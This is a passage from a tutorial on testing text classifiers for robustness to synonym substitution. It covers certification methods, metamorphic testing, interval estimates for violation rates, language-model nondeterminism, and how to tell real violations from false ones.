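The method works well on a network trained with the bounds. It certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the search took over three hours. It can certify almost nothing for a network trained the ordinary way, so a tester who receives a finished classifier can rarely use it.

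The special training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no usable result for BERT with this approach because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Randomised smoothing

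Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the classifier's layers. A program makes many random variants of the text, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common class. *SAFER* draws each word in a variant from a pool of up to 100 related words.

The vote is stable because synonyms have similar pools. If the pools for "film" and "movie" share 95 of 100 words, replacing one with the other can shift a class's share of the vote by at most 5 percentage points. When several words change, the shared fractions multiply. Suppose somebody changes two words, and the least similar permitted substitutes share 95% and 90% of the pool. The largest possible shift is then

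*d* = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

In the worst case, the leading class loses 0.145 and the runner-up gains 0.145, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2*d*, here 0.29. A vote of 70% to 30% qualifies with a lead of 0.40, but a vote of 60% to 40% has a lead of only 0.20.

*SAFER* estimates the shares from 5,000 random variants and, with two classes, requires an extra lead of about 0.05 to cover sampling error. The chance of certifying a text that doesn't meet the condition is then at most 1%, so the proof is statistical, unlike one from trying every variant.

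*SAFER* needs only the classifier's answers, so it also works with large networks. With BERT, it certified correct answers for 87.35% of the IMDB reviews, even when every word could be replaced. With a smaller network, it certified correct answers for only 24.92% of Amazon reviews in five classes.

The size of the pool matters too. These are results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Pool size | Correct on unaltered reviews (%) | Certified correct (%) |
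|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

Larger pools overlap more, which makes certificates easier to get, but they also contain more words that don't fit. *SAFER* fills the pools by following chains of synonyms. The 2022 paper on causal intervention criticises this method for connecting unrelated words and reports that, in the paper's own comparison, *SAFER* lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 96% to 82%.

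The certificate applies only to the result of the vote, so it doesn't cover the classifier used on its own. Using the vote means running the classifier many times for every incoming text, which takes a lot of computation with a large language model. *CluCERT* (2025) develops smoothing certificates for such models. Its experiments use 1,000 variants of each text and 2,000 texts per dataset, or two million variants per dataset. Researchers are also still working on certificates from bounds, for instance in *S-GBT* (2026).

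### The safe radius

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measures robustness by the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from a text, represented as word vectors, to the nearest point where the class changes. If every point within 0.2 of the vector for "strange" keeps the class and the vector for "odd" is 0.1 away, replacing "strange" with "odd" does not change the class.

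The radius is the largest distance within which no replacement can change the class. Computing it exactly takes too long, but two methods bound it. A method related to interval bounds gives a lower bound. A search gives an upper bound by finding a word that changes the class, because the radius can't be larger than the distance to that word.

In practice the two bounds were far apart. For short film reviews with one common set of vectors, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.7% of the largest distance in the vector space. The upper bound averaged 65%, partly because words were counted as 100% when the search found nothing. Most real substitutes fall between the two bounds, where the method is inconclusive. The guaranteed region also contains points that don't correspond to any word, as in the interval example.

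La Malfa and colleagues certified some reviews against replacing a given word with any other word, synonym or not, using word vectors of only 5 or 10 numbers. For another collection, the average guaranteed distance fell from 0.278 with 5 numbers per word to 0.002 with 100. The method doesn't require special training, so it doesn't itself reduce accuracy, but they tested it only on small convolutional and recurrent networks.

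A certificate covers only the substitutions it was computed for. It does not cover "flick" if the synonym list contained only "film" and "movie", or pairs of swaps if it was computed for single swaps. A bad entry in the list is worse than a missing one. If the list allows "cheap" to replace "inexpensive" in a sentiment test, a certificate can show that the classifier gives praise and complaint the same class, and so is wrong about one of them.

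### Which method suits which purpose

Random sampling suits a tester who wants to know how often ordinary differences in wording change the classifier's answer, for example when customers describe the same problem in different words. The tester needs to draw only one or a few variants of each text, as long as there are many texts and each variant replaces a realistic number of words.

A search is the better choice when the tester wants to collect faults to repair, or when other people have a reason to look for the classifier's weak spots. Spammers can reword a message until it gets through, so a low failure rate on random variants is weak evidence that a spam filter will stop them. The tester should set aside time to read the failures and report the search program, its limits and the number of runs.

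For a classifier that is already trained, the only practical way to get a guarantee is usually to test every variant with one or two replacements. Guarantees for many simultaneous replacements require planning before deployment, because the owner has to train the network for interval bounds or have it classify each text by majority vote over many randomly altered copies. The resulting loss of accuracy can be worth it for a filter that people actively try to evade, but is hardly worth it for a program that sorts film reviews.

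## Running the test and reporting the violation rate

Suppose a booking site has a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into "positive" and "negative", and tests it using random sampling with one follow-up input per text. All figures for this site are invented.

### From the written relation to the count

1. **Write down the relation.** The test replaces exactly one noun or adjective per review with a substitute from a fixed list, and the predicted class must stay the same.
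2. **Draw the texts.** The tester picks 1,000 reviews at random from those the classifier handled last year.
3. **Generate the follow-up inputs.** For each review, a program picks one listed word and one of its substitutes at random. It finds no listed word in 352 reviews, so the tester discards them.
4. **Discard bad replacements.** Two readers check the other 648 pairs without seeing the classifier's answers. They reject 48, which leaves 600 valid pairs.
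5. **Classify both versions under identical settings.** This means the same version of the classifier, the same preparation of the text and the same rule for turning scores into a class.
6. **Compare the two classes** in each pair.
7. **Count the violations.** The classes differ in 30 pairs, so the violation rate is 30/600, or 5.0%.

The readers should check the pairs before anyone knows the results, because people tend to look harder for a bad synonym when they know that a pair failed. They should also check the pairs that passed. Otherwise, bad pairs that passed stay in the denominator and the violation rate comes out too low.

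The 352 reviews without a listed word don't belong in the denominator either. Their text never changed, so a deterministic classifier would pass on all of them. Counting these reviews and the 48 rejected pairs as passes would lower the rate to 3.0%. With a short enough word list, counting this way would make almost any classifier look reliable.

The site's report could read: "We drew 1,000 reviews and discarded 352 without a listed word and 48 with an unsuitable replacement. We replaced one word in each of the remaining 600, using a list of 150 words compiled from WordNet and checked by two readers for sentiment. The median review had 48 words. The predicted class changed in 30 of 600 pairs (5.0%)." The site should put the list in an appendix, along with the number of violations for each swap. These counts show whether one swap accounts for a large share of the violations, as it would if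 11 of the 30 came from replacing "tasty" with "flavourful".

### An interval for the rate

Another random draw of reviews would probably give a slightly different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every such result. For a violation rate *p* from *n* independent pairs it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95/600) = 0.0089

The usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × SE, here 3.3% to 6.7%. The formula works badly for small samples and rare failures. With no violations at all, the standard error is zero, as if the tester knew the true rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 100 items and found that these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

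(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the booking site this gives 3.5% to 7.0%. The free Python library SciPy computes it in one line.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for bad swaps that the readers missed, and it doesn't apply to words that aren't on the list. The first formula is still useful for choosing a sample size. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, the site would need about 1,825 valid pairs. Only 60% of its reviews produced a valid pair, so it would have to draw just over 3,000 reviews.

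### A published test with no violations

Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The model had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They altered about 200 short reviews in four ways, including adding negation and replacing words with synonyms from a predefined list. Negation should change the predicted class, and the other three alterations should not.

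| Alteration | Expected class | Reviews with the expected result (%) | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Same | 100.0 | 0.0011 |
| Typing errors | Same | 98.5 | 0.0045 |
| Changed word order | Same | 96.5 | 0.0005 |
| Added negation | Different | 28.5 | 0.0145 |

The true violation rate for synonyms could be above zero despite the 100% pass rate, because a run of passes only sets an upper limit, as with repeated random draws from one text. Even if all 200 reviews contained a replaceable word, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.5%, and it applies only to that word list and to similar reviews.

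Karanam and Bhargav don't say how many reviews contained a listed word. All four percentages are multiples of 0.5, which fits a denominator of 200 in every row. Reviews that the program left unchanged may therefore well have counted as passes. If only 40 reviews had contained a listed word, the upper bound would be 7.2%.

They also don't print the list. Their one example replaces "good" with "great" in "The movie was good", which makes the praise stronger. The sentence stays positive, but the new version should be easier to classify. A classifier can pass many swaps like this and still fail on a less common word of the same strength.

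The paper's text describes typing errors as more harmful than changed word order, but its table shows the opposite. With 200 reviews, the percentages correspond to three failures for typing errors and seven for changed word order, which is too few to rank the two.

It's hard to say what the 28.5% violation rate for negation measures, because some of the altered sentences are hardly negations. One begins "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable". The classifier's answer for that sentence went from negative to positive, which satisfies the relation, yet the paper lists it as a violation.

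### Several follow-up inputs per text

Suppose the booking site now makes five different follow-up inputs from each of its 600 reviews and finds 150 violations in 3,000 pairs, so the rate is still 5.0%. Treating the pairs as 3,000 independent observations would shrink the interval to 4.2%–5.8%, which is too narrow.

The five pairs from one review share nearly all their words and the same source output. If the original review scores 0.51 for "positive", almost any swap can tip it over, while a review that scores 0.99 will probably pass all five times. The violations therefore pile up in a few reviews:

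| Violations among the five pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 546 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Only 54 reviews have any violation. If the violations were independent, about 136 would.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error for related items like these. When every review has the same number of pairs, the calculation is short. The average review has 150/600 = 0.25 violations. The tester subtracts 0.25 from each review's count, squares the result, adds up all 600 squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of pairs:

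SE = √500.5/3,000 = 0.0075

With four extra follow-ups per review, the interval is 3.5% to 6.5%, only slightly narrower than the 3.3% to 6.7% that the same method gave for one pair per review. A tester who can run 3,000 pairs should therefore spread them over more reviews if possible. In Miller's examples, ignoring the clusters made standard errors up to three times too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles clustered results.

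The extra follow-ups do allow a second, stricter measure, in which a review passes only if all five follow-ups keep the class. On this measure, 54 of 600 reviews fail, or 9.0%. Both 5.0% and 9.0% are correct, so the tester has to report whether the denominator is the number of pairs or the number of reviews. The review failure rate also depends on the number of follow-ups, because a review with 20 of them has more chances to fail.

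### Comparing two classifiers

The site is considering replacing its classifier. On the 600 original pairs, the current classifier had 30 violations and the proposed replacement had 18.

| | New one passes | New one fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Current one passes** | 564 | 6 |
| **Current one fails** | 18 | 12 |

The difference is 2.0 percentage points. The test used the same pairs for both classifiers, and Miller advises analysing the differences pair by pair in that case. Each pair counts as 1 if only the current classifier fails, −1 if only the new one fails, and 0 otherwise. These 600 numbers have an average of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.0081, which gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the new classifier probably has fewer violations. If the two rates came from separate samples, the interval would be −0.2 to 4.2 points, and the classifiers might be equally good.

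This conclusion depends only on the 24 pairs on which the classifiers differ. If each classifier were equally likely to be the one that fails on each of these pairs, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. This check is more reliable than the interval when the counts are small.

The comparison is fair only if neither classifier influenced the choice of follow-ups. Searching for follow-ups that fail on the current classifier would make the new one look better than it is.

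### When the classifier is a language model

If the new classifier is a large language model, it receives each review with a fixed instruction, called the prompt. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording the prompt can change the labels even when the prompt's meaning stays the same.

Other settings can change without the tester noticing. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that a date hidden in the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider or developer puts ahead of the user's text, affects the output. Reasoning settings also matter. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice. The effect on its answers was clear with reasoning switched off but barely visible when it reasoned step by step first. Providers also update models without changing their names, so the tester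 should run both versions of a review close together in time.

The model replies in text, which a program has to turn into a class. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Confidence Scoring for Data Annotation with Zero-Shot LLMs*, told their models to put the label between two tags and write nothing else, so that a program could extract it. The tester should set the extraction rules before running the test. A program that only searches for the word "positive" would also find it in "not positive". Some replies, such as "mixed" or a refusal, contain no valid class. The tester should report the number of these separately, unless the site's own software assigns them to a class, in which case the test should assign them the same way.

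A language model may also give different answers to the same input. It normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to calculated probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable option. Its output can still vary, partly because providers process many users' requests together in batches, which can slightly alter the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical when the lab used software that removes the effect of batching.

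Different wording doesn't always mean a different class. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on the same multiple-choice questions at temperature 0. These are GPT-4o's results on two of the eight tasks:

| Task | Same wording in all ten runs (%) | Same answer in all ten runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does a route end where it began? | 46.0 | 99.6 |
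| College mathematics | 0 | 50.0 |

The models are old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Atil and colleagues also found that longer replies were less stable, which is a good reason to ask for only the label.

The test should use the temperature that the site will use, even if setting it to 0 would reduce noise. Miller advises against changing the temperature for that reason alone, because doing so also changes the model's behaviour. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0 anyway, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes.

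The remedy is to classify the unchanged reviews a second time and measure the instability. Cho and colleagues list "no transformation" as a separate relation in their catalogue, although they did not find instability to be a major concern. Kaplan calls this a null test and cites self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from an older study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Suppose the site's language model changes its answer on 6 of the 600 reviews (1.0%) when it classifies the same text again. With synonyms, it changed its answer on 18 (3.0%). The two rates should be about equal if the synonyms had no effect. Here the first rate is a third of the second, so roughly a third of the violations may be due to instability alone. If three reviews changed class in both comparisons, the paired method gives an interval of 0.6 to 3.4 points for the 2.0-point difference.

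When the test uses five follow-ups per review, the tester should also rerun each unchanged review five times, since every extra run is another chance for the answer to change. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used this kind of control for altered maths problems. Repeating the unchanged problems raised the failure rate, but the altered problems raised it further.

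Subtracting one rate from the other can mislead when the model's answer to a review is very unstable. For example, if the model calls the original "positive" in 60% of runs and the follow-up "positive" in 90%, two runs of the original disagree 48% of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the follow-up disagree only 42% of the time. Disagreement is less common even though the synonym had a large effect on the model's answers.

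Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, avoid this problem by running both versions many times and comparing the two sets of answers. Suppose ten runs of the original give "positive" nine times and ten runs of the follow-up give it three times. The tester can shuffle the 20 answers and divide them into two random groups of ten. A gap of six or more arises in about 2% of such shuffles, so the synonym probably made a difference. (Rauba and colleagues designed the method for free text and compare answers by similarity of meaning, but with two classes counting is enough.)

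Testing all 600 pairs this way takes 12,000 runs. It would also flag up to 30 pairs by chance at the usual 5% limit, so the tester needs a stricter limit when judging individual pairs. Rerunning only the pairs that failed takes fewer runs and shows which failures recur, but it misses pairs that passed by chance.

### From agreement to a confidence score

Salimian and colleagues use agreement between versions of a text to estimate how much to trust a label. Their method, Perceived Confidence Scoring, asks a language model to classify the original text and three variants. One variant switches between active and passive voice, one uses a double negative and one replaces keywords with synonyms. If the model labels three of the four versions "biased" and one "unbiased", "biased" scores 75% and "unbiased" 25%.

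The full method gives each kind of version a weight. A label's score is the total weight of the versions that received it, divided by the total weight of all four. For example, if the weights were 0.9 for the original, 0.6 for the change of voice, 0.2 for the double negative and 0.8 for the synonyms, a label that every version except the double negative received would score 2.3/2.5, or 92%. The program compares each label's score with a threshold for that label. If no label passes its threshold, the text keeps the label that the model gave the original. With several models, the program takes a weighted average of their scores and falls back on a majority vote.

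An optimisation program picks the weights and thresholds that give the highest accuracy on texts labelled by people. The full method therefore needs labelled data, but you can run the synonym test or compute the simple 75% score without it.

Salimian and colleagues tried the method on three small open models and four collections of 135 to 405 texts. Accuracy rose in every case when a single model did the labelling. The largest gain was from 68% to 86%, for Gemma on news articles labelled as biased or unbiased.

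The score may not account for all of that gain. In that case, the published threshold for the first of the two labels is only 0.02, and each of the four versions carries more than 2% of the weight. If the program checks the labels in the order of the published formula, one version with the first label is enough to make that label the result. This would correct a model that uses the first label too rarely, whether or not its answers agree.

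Low agreement can also come from a variant that doesn't clearly keep the original meaning. On a collection of positive, negative and neutral texts, Llama 3 correctly classified 64% of the originals and 65% of the synonym versions, but only 43% of the double negatives. One of the published double negatives changes "strongly criticised" to "didn't weakly criticise", which could also mean there was no criticism.

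## Deciding whether a violation is the classifier's fault

The booking site's classifier changed its answer in 30 of 600 pairs, but these weren't necessarily all mistakes. Although two readers approved the replacements beforehand, they may have missed some that changed a review's meaning. If a replacement turned a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the classifier was right to change its answer. In a test without such a check, replacements like this can account for most of the violations.

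### What a violation implies

If the replacement kept the true class, at least one of the classifier's two answers is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If the replacement changed the true class, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. The table has an invented example of each case, for a classifier whose only classes are "positive" and "negative".

| Original → replacement | True classes | Predicted classes | Meaning of the violation |
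|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was tasty" → "flavourful" | Positive, positive | Positive, negative | Real: the second answer is wrong |
| "Our waiter ignored us" → "server" | Negative, negative | Positive, negative | Real: the first answer is wrong |
| "The chef's style is youthful" → "juvenile" | Positive, negative | Positive, negative | False: both answers are right |
| "The meal went at a leisurely pace" → "sluggish" | Positive, negative | Negative, positive | Bad replacement, but both answers are wrong |
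| "We ate at noon" → "midday" | None | Positive, negative | Undecidable: neither text gives an opinion |

Four of the five rows have the same outputs, "positive" and then "negative", so the tester has to read the texts to tell these cases apart. The classifier made two errors on the "leisurely" pair, but they don't show that it treats synonyms differently, because the two words aren't synonyms here. The tester should drop that pair from the synonym test and can report the errors separately.

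With three or more classes, the two answers can differ and both be wrong, even after a good replacement. A classifier with a "neutral" class might label the "tasty soup" text neutral and the "flavourful soup" text negative, when both are positive.

Cho and colleagues report a real violation by GPT-4, which was asked whether a statement about a man performing follows from a description of him. It answered "neutral" (the statement neither follows nor is ruled out) for the original and "entailment" (it follows) for a paraphrase. The first answer was right, since the man could have been playing at home. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a program changed "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork". A sentiment classifier that changes its answer from "negative" to "positive" here has classified both sentences correctly.

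### Why good classifiers produce mostly false violations

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 pairs and 5% of the replacements change the true class. That is 500 pairs, and the classifier's answer changes on 90% of them, which gives 450 false violations. In the other 9,500 pairs the class stays the same, but the classifier wrongly changes its answer on 2% of them, which gives 190 real violations. The violation rate is 640 in 10,000, or 6.4%, and about 70% of the violations are false. (A few of the 450 may be pairs like the "leisurely" one, but a good classifier rarely gets both texts wrong.)

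Medical screening for a rare disease has the same problem. When few people are ill, even a small rate of false alarms among the healthy can produce more false positives than true ones. Here, the classifier's mistakes correspond to the rare disease, and violations caused by bad replacements correspond to the false alarms.

The next table changes only the 2%, the rate at which the classifier stumbles over harmless replacements.

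| Wrong changes on harmless replacements | Real violations | False violations | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 450 | 83% |
| 2% | 190 | 450 | 70% |
| 5% | 475 | 450 | 49% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 450 | 19% |

As a classifier improves, a larger share of its violations are false, because it makes fewer real errors but the test still contains the same bad replacements. A perfect classifier would have 500 violations, all of them false, because its answer would change whenever a replacement changed the correct class. A violation rate of 5% could therefore come from a perfect classifier.

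If a better word list reduces the proportion of replacements that change the class to 1%, the original classifier produces 90 false violations and 198 real ones, so the share of violations that are false falls from 70% to 31%.

### A large test of three language models

All these percentages are invented. To find out how many violations are real in practice, somebody has to read them, and Cho and colleagues did so after a very large test. They ran 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model built on Mixtral 8x7B. The models performed four tasks:

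- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- sentiment analysis of film reviews
- answering questions about a passage
- naming the relation between two things mentioned in a text

Cho and colleagues drew 1,000 items from a standard dataset for each task. They report 561,267 tests in the text but 549,548 in the results table. Overall, 18% of the tests ended in a violation, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, followed by Llama with 18% and Hermes 2 with 21%. By task, the rate was 12% for questions, 17% for inference, 25% for sentiment and 32% for naming relations.

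For synonym replacement, the violation rate was 19% of 24,175 tests, with all tasks and models pooled. This isn't the share of pairs whose class changed, because only the inference task has a short fixed list of answers. In the sentiment task the models returned a number, and the program Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe in *LLMORPH* treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.1. They point out that replacing "great" with "superb" may raise the score, which could break the relation even though both reviews are positive.

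Hermes 2 also wrote the follow-up inputs for the more complicated relations, including synonym replacement. Cho and colleagues ran preliminary checks on its rewrites but did not formally validate them, and they acknowledge that using a model to test itself may bias the results. Hermes 2 had the highest violation rate of the three models, so there is little sign that this made the test easier for it, though it may simply be the weakest model.

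All three models are old, so their violation rates are mainly of historical interest. Cho and colleagues' findings on false violations should stay useful longer, because many false violations come from the word replacement rather than from the model.

### Which of the two answers was wrong

Cho and colleagues' datasets came with human labels for the original texts, so they could also check each source output against those labels. The table gives the percentage of tests in each group.

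| Relation | Source output | Synonym replacement (%) | All 36 relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Right | 56 | about 53 |
| Holds | Wrong | 25 | about 27 |
| Violated | Right | 11 | about 11 |
| Violated | Wrong | 8 | about 10 |

In 42% of synonym violations, the model had already misclassified the original text, so the synonym did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

In the other 11 of every 19 violations, the source output was right. Cho and colleagues infer that the follow-up output was probably wrong, and they present these violations as faults that labelled data would have missed. This overcounts the faults. If a replacement changes the right answer and the model changes its output to match, the relation fails even though both outputs are right. Some of the 11% must be false violations like this, but we can't tell how many because the labels cover only the original texts.

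### How many violations were real

Three authors then drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation and divided them among themselves to review. A web page showed them both inputs and both outputs with the differences highlighted. They judged 62% of the sampled violations to be real.

The number of violations inspected is 937 in the paper's introduction and 967 in its results section. Three violations from each of the 324 combinations would make 972, but some relations hardly ever failed, so either number is possible. The group's two later papers use 937. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

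The sampling method matters more. Taking the same number of violations from every combination stops a few failure-prone relations from filling the sample, but it also means that 62% isn't the share of all violations in the test that are real. Suppose one relation produces 90 violations, of which 10% are real, and another produces 10, of which 90% are real. With equal samples from each, about half of the sampled violations would be real, although only 18 of the full 100 are. Multiplying the test's overall violation rate of 18% by 0.62 therefore doesn't give a reliable rate of real faults.

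The 62% also shouldn't be applied to the synonym test. Cho and colleagues chart the results for each relation but give no percentage for synonym replacement, and they say in *LLMORPH* that the false share ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The paper doesn't report how often the three readers agreed.

The most common cause of false violations was a bad change to the input. For example, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is hard to recognise. Other false violations came from comparing the outputs. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related could correctly answer "son" in one run and "successor" in the other, and the program counted this as a violation. The inference task had no comparison problems because its three answers can be compared exactly. A tester whose classifier has a fixed list of classes can therefore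 expect most false violations to come from the replacements.

The false share of 38% that Cho and colleagues report looks rather high next to earlier work on language software, though they call it comparable. They list the lowest and highest false share from each of 15 earlier studies, mostly of translation and question answering. In 11 of them, even the highest was below 38%.

### A violation that recurs can still be false

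Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times to see whether the failures were due to randomness in the models. Counting the first run, 62% of these tests failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that most of the failures are reliable, which is fair, although the other 38% failed in at most five runs.

It would be easy to go one step further and treat a violation that keeps coming back as a real one. Their results for the inspected violations contradict that:

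| Type of violation | Failed in all ten runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Real | 21 |
| False, because of a bad change to the input | 46 |
| False, for any reason | 23 |

Repeating a test can reveal an unstable answer, but it can't show whether "juvenile" was a fair substitute for "youthful". A model that understands the text will respond to a bad replacement in every run.

### Filtering violations automatically

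In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small models trained for classification, which are closer to the subject here. They used film reviews, news and reports from the software site GitHub, and started only from texts that the classifier got right. For each text, they found the word that most influenced the classifier's answer. In one version of the test they deleted that word, and in another a language model removed it or replaced it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb".

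They counted the changed answers before and after an automatic filter. One part of the filter estimates whether each text implies the other and rejects the pair if either estimate is too low. The other part rejects texts that the change has made much less natural. These are the percentages of altered texts on which DistilBERT changed its answer:

| Texts | Deletion, before filter | Deletion, after | Rewording, before filter | Rewording, after |
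|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 17.57 | 1.71 | 7.10 | 2.54 |
| News | 2.37 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| GitHub reports | 4.03 | 2.42 | 11.08 | 8.48 |

Chen and Besenk conclude that tests without such a filter substantially overestimate how fragile a classifier is. Such tests probably do overestimate it, especially for film reviews, where deleting the most influential word often deletes the opinion. But the filter also rejects good pairs, so the drop from 17.57 to 1.71 doesn't mean that nine out of ten violations were false. When Chen and Besenk had people judge a sample of altered texts, 94.7% of the pairs that the filter accepted had kept their label, but so had 66 of the 108 that it rejected.

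The filter also accepts some bad pairs. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The scores printed beside it would pass both parts of the filter, but many readers would say the change turns praise into criticism.

The same annotators judged that 89.8% of the rewordings kept the label. About one in ten did not, which is twice the 5% assumed in the calculation above, even though a fairly recent language model wrote the rewordings. The true share of changed labels could be higher, because the annotators saw the original text and its label next to the altered version, which may have biased them towards calling the label unchanged.

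### How to inspect violations

An automatic filter can reduce the number of violations to read, but people have to decide which of the remaining ones are real, as in the test with 10,000 pairs and 640 violations.

1. Draw 200 violations at random from the 640. If some replacements are rare but important, the tester can draw extra violations for them, but must then give each group its proper weight in the total.
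2. Check that the program read the classifier's outputs correctly. If it didn't, the violation is false and nobody needs to label the texts.
3. Separate the pairs, which gives 400 single texts, and add the texts of 100 pairs that passed. Shuffle them all and remove any highlighting.
4. Ask three people to label each text for the classifier's task, with "can't tell" as an extra option. Nobody should see both versions of a text, or the classifier's answers.
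5. Measure how well the annotators agree.
6. Put the pairs back together and compare the majority labels. If both texts have the same label, the violation is real, and the label shows which answer was wrong. If the labels differ, the replacement probably changed the class. If either text has no majority label, or most people chose "can't tell", the pair stays undecided.

Having annotators label one text at a time keeps the other version and the classifier's answers from influencing them, and it gives them the same task the classifier had.

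However, two groups of people may label an ambiguous review differently even when the replacement made no difference, and violations tend to involve ambiguous reviews. The tester should therefore check whether the new word explains the difference in each pair with different labels. If it doesn't, the pair belongs with the undecided ones. The 100 pairs that passed show how often the two groups disagree in this way about ordinary reviews.

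A common measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90% of the texts and would agree on 50% by guessing, κ is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chen and Besenk report 0.50, which they call moderate, for a version of κ that allows more than two annotators. With agreement that low, the tester should check whether the annotators' instructions define the classes clearly before blaming the classifier.

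Suppose the inspection finds 58 real violations, 132 false ones and 10 undecided. The real share is then 29%, or 34% if all the undecided ones are real. Multiplying these by the violation rate of 6.4% gives a corrected rate of 1.9% to 2.2%. The real share comes from a sample, so it needs its own interval.

The same correction works for published results. The 3,262 apparent failures in 8,000 cases that Huang and colleagues sampled are a rate of 40.8%. With 44% false alarms, the corrected rate is 40.8% × 0.56, or about 22.8%, which is roughly 1,827 cases. Their paper gives 1,435 instead, which is 44% of 3,262, so it seems to have counted the false alarms as the real errors. (Even 1,827 is approximate, because they sampled the same number of cases from each of five datasets.)

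The tester should publish both the raw rate and the corrected rate, since other people may disagree about which violations are real. The booking site could write: "The predicted class changed in 640 of 10,000 pairs (6.4%). We inspected 200 of these violations, chosen at random. We judged 58 to be real and 132 to be false, and could not decide on 10. We therefore estimate the rate of real violations at 1.9% to 2.2%."

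It also helps to report what caused the false violations. *LGMT* (2026), which tests logical reasoning in language models, reports the share of inspected violations that are false and counts changes of meaning separately from misread outputs. *SANE* (2026), which tests language models that grade text, distinguishes whether the altered text contains the requested change from whether the expected relation applies to that pair. In a synonym test, the requested change is missing if the program inserted the wrong form of a word, which is a programming error. If "juvenile" replaced "youthful" as requested but changed the text's correct class, the word list needs correcting, and all pairs with that replacement need to be removed, including those that passed.

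This procedure brings back the human labels that the test was supposed to make unnecessary, but only for 600 texts instead of 20,000.

### When false violations are acceptable

A tester who is looking for faults to repair can tolerate many false violations. In the example, 190 of the 640 violations are real, about one in three, compared with one in 53 among pairs chosen at random. Each false violation takes perhaps half a minute to read.

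Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends a second use for the test, as a low-effort warning signal when a model, a prompt or the setting in which people use it changes. He accepts that some false violations are unavoidable and suggests watching for drift in the violation rate. This works fairly well because the bad replacements are the same each time. If a new version of the classifier wrongly changes its answer on 5% of the harmless replacements instead of 2%, the violation rate rises from 6.4% to about 9.3%, and the whole increase comes from real faults.

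The violation rate can also rise because the classifier has improved. If a new version correctly changes its answer for 98% of the replacements that really change the text's class, instead of 90%, it produces 40 more violations, all false. When the rate rises, someone should read the new violations before anyone rejects the new version.

Cho and colleagues consider some false violations less critical when a program automatically uses violations to train a model, but Huang and colleagues warn that such cases can make the model worse. The warning seems more convincing when the program gives the altered text its old label. Most of the false violations are then texts that the classifier had labeled correctly, and training on them would teach it errors, such as treating "juvenile" as praise.

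False violations are least acceptable in a published robustness score, because people use it to compare classifiers without reading any pairs. Suppose a second classifier takes the same 10,000-pair test. It correctly changes its answer in only 40% of the pairs where the true class changes, and wrongly changes it in 3% of the pairs where the class stays the same, so it is worse than the first in both respects. It has 200 false violations and 285 real ones, a total rate of about 4.9%, so it looks more robust than the first classifier, whose rate is 6.4%. Counting only real violations reverses the order, with 1.9% for the first classifier and 2.9% for the second.

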